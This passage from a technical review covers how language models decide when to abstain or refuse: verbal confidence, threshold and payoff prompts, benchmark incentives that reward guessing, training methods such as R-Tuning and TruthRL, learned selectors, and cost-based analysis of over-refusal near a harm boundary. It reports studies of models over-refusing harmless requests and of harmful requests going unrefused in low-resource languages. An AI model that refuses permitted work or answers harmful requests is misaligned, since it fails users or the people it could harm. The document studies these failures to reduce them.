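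Confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention. In a separate request, each model rated its first-phase answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the calibrated probabilities. (The paper's main text gives 0.90 for GPT-4o's probabilities on the calibration questions and doesn't explain the difference.) Yet in all four models, adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of abstention. Reliance on such a weak signal, if the models do use it to decide, would help explain why GPT-4o withheld so many right answers. Probes on Gemma's activations also found information about when it would abstain that neither measure contained, but the researchers could not identify this information.

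### Newer models

None of these models is current, and newer ones may behave quite differently. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a similar design with 2,000 SimpleQA questions for most models and 500 for Qwen 3 235B. The table separates abstentions by whether the model's answer was right when it was earlier forced to give one.

| Model | Abstained overall | When the first answer was wrong | When the first answer was right |
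|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 75% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9% | 13% | 7% |

The newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 rarely abstained, and Gemma 4 withheld right answers almost as often as wrong ones. Abstaining on 15% of the questions would have raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 58% to 59%, if it had otherwise kept its first answers. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold in their usual mode.

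Gemma 3 abstained on 68% of the questions here but on 27% in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. An implied threshold is therefore better understood as a property of a model in a particular test than of the model alone.

### Thresholds for free-text answers

With four numbered answers and a fifth number for abstaining, the model still chooses from a finite set of labels. Moon tested stated thresholds on short free-text answers to trivia questions. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a given threshold. In half of the comparisons, Moon added a line asking the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the shares of questions on which the models abstained:

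| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 50%, with added line | 90%, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

The added line had a large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. The line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%, and from 4% to 54% when the prompt gave no threshold. Rewording the rule also changed the rate, with two paraphrases leading to 35% and 10% abstention at the 75% threshold.

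A model that abstains on nearly everything at both 50% and 90% could be following the rule, if it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. But without the added line, average abstention fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose, which can't happen if models apply the threshold to fixed estimates. Models also made inconsistent decisions on individual questions, declining an average of 13.5% of them at one threshold and answering them at a higher one.

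Moon also tested whether poor confidence estimates were the main problem by giving the model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt showed this probability alongside the answer and asked whether to give the answer under the rule, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. A model that responded gradually would also score well below 1, but 0.04 is low even for such a model. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better when given the probability, at 0.46 and 0.31. Even so, as the table shows, their abstention on their own answers rose by only about three points.

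### Announcing payoffs

A prompt can state the consequences of each choice instead of a threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, those penalties correspond to confidence thresholds from 0 to 99%. The models hardly changed how often they abstained. Their stated confidence was still informative, and at high penalties, applying a threshold to it afterwards would have avoided large losses.

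Those prompts penalised errors, and *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rewards abstention. The researchers prompted the model to state its confidence and told it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt, and the researchers did not train the model. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, so they could count how many withheld answers would have been right. Their summary score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, so abstaining at random would score about 0 and perfect abstention 1.

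On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the paper compares this prompt with a threshold applied afterwards to the model's stated confidence, chosen so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The prompt scored higher than the threshold for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28), but lower for GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48). The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7%, but this is the mean of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

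Both methods were more dependable than telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Under that instruction, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and more of those answers were wrong. Without the request to state its confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many more right answers. The principles also helped, and adding them improved Gemini and Llama more than adding the reward for abstaining did.

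GPT-5 mini did not appear to work out a threshold from the payoffs, however. The formula for turning rewards into a threshold gives 70% for the payoffs above. Zong and colleagues tried some extreme values:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
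| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 changed almost nothing, although it should have stopped nearly all answers. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a large effect. A right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should then have abstained every time, but it still gave two thirds of its right answers. A developer can use payoffs to make a model more or less cautious, but can't calculate in advance how cautious it will be.

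### Comparing the prompt with an outside filter

Moon compared the prompt that included the "I abstain" line with a filter outside the model. With the filter, the model always answered, and the system showed the answer only if calibrated P(True) was above the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the filter let through answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, while the prompted models answered 7 to 9% at all three. At 50%, the prompted models' answers were right more often (82% against 71%), but the filter scored clearly higher because it let through many more answers. At 75%, Moon found no clear difference in score.

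The filter's advantage over the prompt depends on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than the prompt and worse than abstaining on every question. Choosing among prompt wordings also takes graded answers, however. Developers could also train the model to respond to the number in its prompt. Terven and colleagues use a single scoring rule to compare threshold prompts with trained models and filters.

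## Training a model to abstain or a filter to select its answers

A model can be prompted to abstain, but its training may have taught it to guess. Kalai and colleagues trace this to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Developers use these scores to choose between models, training data and methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

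Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

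### Stating the penalty in the test

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
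|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers the score when errors carry no penalty and raises it when each error loses a point, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. So the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty also helps models without the safeguard, as all four scored higher when they knew it. But they were still overconfident, and at stated penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

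Some developers already report scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also suggest adding the scoring rule to the prompt.

One objection to abstention is that users want answers. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Hacker News commenter who noted that, by OpenAI's figures, more than half of responses would be "I don't know", and that "Nobody would use something that did that". GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, but those questions are unusually hard, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. When the prompt set no penalty for errors, the same model abstained on 1.5% of the questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%. A harder problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how serious a mistake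 would be.

### Examples from the edge of a model's knowledge

Changing the tests affects training only indirectly. A developer can also train the model on examples of when to be unsure. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, build these examples from an ordinary set of questions with known answers:

1. Have the model answer each question once.
2. If it is right, put the question in the "certain" set. If it is wrong, put it in the "uncertain" set.
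3. Write out each question with its correct answer, then ask whether the answer is accurate. Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Train the model to predict the answer and the statement of certainty.

The correct answer stays in the uncertain examples, so the model still learns from them. After training, the developer combines the probability of the certainty statement with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score.

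The researchers compared R-Tuning with ordinary training on the same questions, using three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of the 12 single-dataset comparisons. For the largest model, it raised average precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 52% to 69% on subjects that were in the training data and from 67% to 77% on subjects that were not. For the smallest model, average precision on MMLU was about 25% with either method.

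Comparing one answer with the reference is a crude test of a model's knowledge, because a lucky guess counts as certain. In another version, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers varied and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This generally gave a higher average precision than the single-answer test.

Both versions label the questions before training starts, so the labels can become outdated as the model changes. Both versions also train the model to reproduce these labels without penalizing worse mistakes more heavily.

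### Rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without labels for what the model knows. The model samples several responses to a question, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

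The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. With $r_i$ as the reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, both have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention has the higher advantage.

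The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included retrieved documents. The two-way reward gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 59% |
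| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 55% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

The three-way reward produced about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, and about 29 fewer wrong ones. It also produced more right answers than the untrained model, which no filter on that model's answers could do. R-Tuning did much worse here than in its own paper, but Wei and colleagues used a variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know" when none of 256 sampled answers is right.

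They also varied the reward for abstaining. Each value implies a different threshold, and these are the results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but their measure of success also gives zero for abstaining. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 points per 100 questions, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with zero. The best training reward does not always match the value to the user, since the model trained with −0.5 does not score highest when an abstention loses half a point. Still, the developer has to decide before training what an abstention is worth, and a different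 value may require a new model.

More elaborate rewards have brought less improvement. Wei and colleagues tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model never got right, but this did slightly worse on CRAG than the plain three-way reward. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention reward according to the other responses in the group, which it uses as a sign of the model's confidence. This beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

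### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can avoid fixing the threshold during training by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a probability $q$ that the answer is right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

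The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating $p$ as its confidence.

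This does not work with every measure of accurate confidence. If the developer replaced the squared error with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving one. The squared error avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

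The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information needed to answer. The table compares their method with training for correctness alone and with a separate classifier that scores the answers of the correctness-trained model. The "new datasets" columns show averages over six other datasets.

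| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy. Its advantage over the classifier was modest on HotpotQA and larger in ranking answers from the new datasets. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was badly calibrated.

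Later work is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that such a reward lowered calibration error without raising AUROC. They point out that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to output, so if it never outputs "40%", training cannot reward that value. On coding problems, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even models trained this way mostly used a few confidence values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

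### A learned selector

A developer can train a second component to judge a model's answers instead of changing the model itself. Terven and colleagues compared such a selector with reinforcement learning in October 2026. They used Qwen3-14B with extended reasoning turned off. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. They ran each kind of training with three random seeds.

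To train the selector, the researchers had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions. They then trained a small set of added weights to predict, from the text of the question and answer, whether the answer matched a reference. The selector outputs its own version of P(True), which they calibrated on another 500 questions. The baseline filtered answers by the original model's calibrated P(True).

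The four reinforcement-learning variants gave a reward of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The first three set $\tau$ to the threshold in the prompt, and the last fixed it at 0.75 in the reward. The variants also differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once and whether each question appeared with one threshold or three. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85. Each cell gives the average score, the coverage and the selective risk across both test thresholds.

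| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 / 79.4% / 42.9% | −0.279 / 57.1% / 74.1% |
| Groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 / 27.5% / 28.7% | −0.038 / 12.8% / 55.6% |
| Groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 / 31.0% / 25.7% | −0.036 / 12.5% / 54.1% |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds | 0.009 / 27.6% / 22.1% | −0.023 / 10.0% / 48.5% |
| The same with a fixed penalty | −0.027 / 46.3% / 31.0% | −0.077 / 23.4% / 58.5% |
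| Calibrated P(True) filter | 0.024 / 20.2% / 23.0% | −0.031 / 10.7% / 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 / 30.9% / 14.5% | −0.012 / 9.5% / 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 / 0% / undefined | 0 / 0% / undefined |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered about 31% of questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and had a lower error rate. It outscored the filter with all three seeds, and the 99% interval for the difference in score was 0.010 to 0.026. Refitting the filter's probability curve on the same 8,000 training labels didn't change its score, so the selector's advantage doesn't come merely from having more graded answers.

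Nearly all the selector's gain in average coverage comes from the stricter threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter and the selector both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector reduced selective risk from 23% to 16%. At 0.85, the filter released only two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% with a selective risk of 11%.

The reinforcement-learning results do not show which variant is best. Larger groups, more thresholds and a penalty that follows the prompt each raised the average score, but the 99% intervals for all three changes included zero. With the last change, the score rose by 0.051 and 0.075 for two seeds and fell by 0.019 for the third.

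Training still had an effect, since all four variants had far fewer errors among their answers than the untrained model with the same kind of prompt. An earlier study by the same researchers compared a reward that penalized errors with one that gave zero to both errors and abstentions. The penalty improved the score in all six combinations of model and dataset, including by 0.167 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, which directly supports the incentive argument.

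### How the error penalty can disappear

A reward that penalises errors doesn't always teach the model to abstain. Terven and colleagues show that the penalty can cancel out of the training signal. Let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the response is an answer and 0 if it is an abstention. The reward is $R_i = c_i - \tau a_i$. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, whose size is $G$:

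$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

If every response is an answer, each reward contains the same $-\tau$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$A_i = c_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} c_j.$$

Suppose the model answers eight times and is right three times. Each right answer has an advantage of $1 - 2/7$, or 0.71, and each wrong one has $-3/7$, or −0.43. These values are the same at a threshold of 0.60 as at 0.90, so the model learns which answers are better but not whether it should have abstained.

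The threshold reappears when one response is an abstention. If one of the wrong answers had been "I don't know", its advantage would be $\tau - 3/7$, which is 0.17 at a threshold of 0.60 and 0.47 at 0.90. When only one response is an abstention, its advantage is the threshold minus the share of the other responses that are right. This is the comparison in Chow's rule, with the model's success rate as the probability.

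A model that rarely abstains will therefore be slow to learn to abstain. If it abstains on a question 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight contain an abstention, and only 8% of groups of four. GRPO has the same weakness, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change their standard deviation either.

This may partly explain the uneven results across seeds, but Terven and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. The untrained model already abstained on about a fifth of the TriviaQA questions, so at least some groups probably contained both answers and abstentions.

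### Transfer and grading

On NQ-Open, even the selector scored below a system that always abstains. It ranked answers better than the original P(True), with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for the new questions. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Recalibrating the selector on NQ-Open might have fixed part of the problem, but the researchers did not do this.

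The grading was also too strict. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference after minor changes such as removing punctuation. The researchers checked 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing a label for each and one person reviewing it. They found that the automatic grader had marked 40 right answers wrong but no wrong answers right. The grader's true error rate is unknown because they deliberately sampled different kinds of responses.

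Correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA, which went from 0.0183 to 0.0180. The selector's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. Grading errors may therefore explain part of the poor result on NQ-Open, but the corrected score still doesn't show that using the selector is better than always abstaining.

### Choosing between the methods

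The selector is the easiest to control after training. On 200 TriviaQA questions, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced its coverage from 46% to 1% and its selective risk from 16% to zero. For the best reinforcement-learning variant, the same change reduced coverage only from 30% to 25%, and selective risk stayed near 25%. Each selector run took about 40 minutes on one machine, after nearly two hours to prepare the answers, while each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours. The selector also leaves the answering model unchanged, so it avoids the risk that training the model to abstain will increase over-refusal. However, it adds a scoring step to every answer and can't correct wrong answers.

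A three-way reward makes more sense when the developer knows in advance how harmful errors will be and also wants better answers. The trained model needs no extra step to decide whether to abstain. TruthRL's training on factual questions also helped on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. Transfer was weaker on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, where both TruthRL models gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without retrieved documents. Always abstaining would have scored higher.

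R-Tuning has the simplest training procedure, and its original form provides a confidence score, so the developer can still adjust the threshold. The main risk is that the model abstains on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, the version in Wei and colleagues' comparison abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the untrained model solved 83.0%. That version replaces answers with "I don't know", which may have contributed to this, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the original recipe.

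The confidence reward has the best evidence for questions unlike the training data, because models trained with it ranked answers from new datasets better than separately trained classifiers did. Damani and colleagues suggest that it helps to reason about uncertainty and to use the same network to answer and to judge. Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate component, but they did not test a confidence reward, and their reinforcement-learning runs used only 504 questions, compared with 20,000 for Damani and colleagues. A developer able to train both should use the same training questions for each and compare them on questions from a different source.

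## Refusing harmful requests near the boundary

When a model may not know the answer, it abstains in a band on both sides of the decision boundary, where either label could easily be wrong. For a system that screens requests for harm, refusal is already one of the two labels, "answer" and "refuse". Near the boundary, answering and refusing have similar expected losses, so closeness to the boundary is no reason to refuse, and a system that refuses every doubtful request will over-refuse.

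### A threshold from two error costs

Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$. Answering a harmful request costs $C_a$, refusing a harmless one costs $C_r$, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is $pC_a$ for answering and $(1-p)C_r$ for refusing, so the system should refuse when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_a + C_r} = \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{C_a}{C_r}.$$

If wrongly answering is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 0.1% if wrongly answering is 999 times as bad.

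Suppose 1,000 people ask how to pick a front-door lock, 30 of them are burglars, and answering one burglar is as bad as wrongly refusing 19 other people. Answering everyone is then as bad as 570 wrong refusals, while refusing everyone causes 970, so the system should answer. With 80 burglars, the figures are 1,520 and 920, so it should refuse. Both cases are close to the 5% threshold at which the better decision changes.

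### Where a third action fits

A limited reply could explain how locks work and suggest a locksmith, but leave out the instructions. Suppose this costs 0.3 if the request is harmless, because the user gets only part of what they wanted, and 2 if it is harmful, because the reply still helps a little. These are the expected costs at several probabilities of harm:

| Probability of harm | Answer | Limited reply | Refuse |
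|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 3.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 1.15 | 0.50 |

The limited reply has the lowest expected loss between about 1.7% and 26%. Adding this third action therefore restores a band around the boundary, as in Chow's rule, but most of the band lies above 5% because the losses are unequal.

If a human reviewer always decides correctly and each review adds a loss of 0.5, the system should ask for a review when the probability of harm is between 2.6% and 50%. A review that adds a loss of more than 0.95 is never worthwhile, because without review the system can expect to lose at most 0.95 if it picks the decision with the lower expected loss. A clarifying question adds a smaller loss, but it helps only if the reply changes the probability of harm, and the reply may not do so because a burglar can also claim to be locked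 out.

### Margins for harm and for refusal

To apply the threshold, the developer needs an estimate of $p$, which can come from a classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's logit for "harmful" and $\tau$ is its threshold, the margin is $g(x) - \tau$, which is positive when the classifier labels the request harmful. If the classifier is calibrated, a cost ratio of 19 corresponds to $\tau = -\ln 19$, or about −2.94.

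Developers often train harm classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, although harmful ones may be rare in use. Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful, and the system should refuse any request with more than a 5% probability of harm. If a classifier calibrated on the equal mixture gives a request an 80% probability of harm, the odds are 4 to 1 on that mixture but 4 to 99 in use, or a probability of 3.9%. The system should therefore answer that request, and refuse only when the classifier's probability is above 84%.

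Another margin measures the model's own preference for refusing. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define it for a prompt $x$ as

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful reply} \mid x),$$

using one written refusal and one written helpful reply. A positive margin means that the model gives the refusal a higher probability. This doesn't mean that the request is harmful, since a model that over-refuses has a positive margin on harmless requests too.

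Response length affects this margin. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token refusal has a margin of 55 over a 100-token helpful reply solely because it is shorter. Chen and colleagues report average margins between −0.15 and 0.22, so they probably averaged over tokens.

### Errors at small margins

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how classifier margins relate to two errors, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same prompts translated into 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 44% in the six with the least. In those six languages, the models also refused about 10% of harmless prompts.

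The models' activations still contained information about harm. The researchers scored each prompt's harmfulness by projecting its activations onto a direction learned from the ten high-resource languages. This score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Part of the problem was therefore the models' threshold for refusing, much as a logit gap can rank answers well but have its threshold in the wrong place.

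As a remedy, the researchers trained a classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and reset its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They then steered the model towards refusal when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and towards answering otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%.

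The table gives the average distance from the classifier's threshold, regardless of side. The scale of this distance differs between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
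| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

Harmful prompts that the models still failed to refuse were closer to the threshold than those the method corrected. Harmless prompts that the models began to refuse were also closer to the threshold than those they kept answering. Refusing every prompt with a small margin would therefore fix some errors and create others.

These are averages with no measure of spread, and Llama's two figures for harmful prompts are close. The margins come from the added classifier, so they don't show how near a prompt was to the model's own boundary. In 68% of the remaining failures for Qwen, 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma, the classifier had correctly labelled the prompt as harmful but the model still didn't refuse it. A better threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures, but not most of Qwen's.

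The researchers chose thresholds that maximised F1, a score that combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms without accounting for how bad the developer considers each. A developer who considers one of these errors 19 times as bad as the other could need a different threshold, even with the same classifier.

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, also looked for over-refusal near a boundary. They reduced each prompt's last-layer activations to two dimensions and plotted them. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals often lay between them. This supports the idea of a boundary, but two dimensions leave out most of the activations, and the plot doesn't show the probability of refusal at any point.

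The researchers then used this pattern to build MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in seven languages. They selected prompts whose activations had shifted from a harmful original in the direction typical of wrongly refused prompts. The set is useful for finding over-refusal, but it can't independently confirm where in activation space over-refusal occurs, because they chose the prompts by the location of their activations.

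### How training changes the refusal margin

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it more likely to refuse harmless ones that look similar. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues explained this using gradients, which give the direction in which each training example changes the model's parameters. Let $\bar g$ be the average loss gradient for harmful prompts paired with refusals. For a harmless prompt, let $g_r$ be the loss gradient for a refusal and $g_h$ the one for a helpful reply. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful prompts changes the harmless prompt's refusal margin by approximately

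$$\eta\,\langle g_r - g_h,\ \bar g\rangle.$$

A harmless prompt's margin rises if learning to refuse harmful prompts is more like learning to refuse that prompt than like learning to answer it. In three models, 70 to 84% of the harmless prompts tested met a condition that guarantees this rise for small enough training steps. The predicted and actual changes had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37, so much of the variation in the margins remains unexplained.

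The researchers then trained the models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful replies, and 100 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful replies. In one version, they removed the part of each suspicious-looking prompt's gradient that lay along the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients. These are the average refusal margins on suspicious-looking harmless prompts that the researchers had kept out of training:

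| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.187 | −0.086 | −0.141 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.215 | −0.093 | −0.118 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.159 | −0.081 | −0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful replies to suspicious-looking prompts accounts for 83 to 92% of the total reduction. Gradient removal adds a smaller improvement.

The full method also trains the model to separate its activations for harmful prompts from those for prompts that only look suspicious. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal test, Llama-2-7B answered 26% of the harmless prompts before training, 66% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% with the full method. Its safety score on one test of harmful requests stayed at 96% throughout, while on another it fell from 99.8% to 98.6% with the full method. The full method therefore reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety,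 although these are old models.

The average margin is an imperfect predictor of behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Gemma's average margin from 0.187 to −0.086, but Gemma then answered slightly fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts (58%, down from 62%). The margin can rise on some prompts while the average falls, and it compares only two of the many replies the model could write.

### Pairs that differ only in intent

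A model can score well on ordinary tests by refusing whole topics. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) designed a test that exposes this in *Safety for Whom?*. Under their policy, a model should refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. In September 2026, they reported results for Qwen3-8B on 1,539 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair concern the same subject, but one asks for something the policy forbids and the other has a legitimate purpose.

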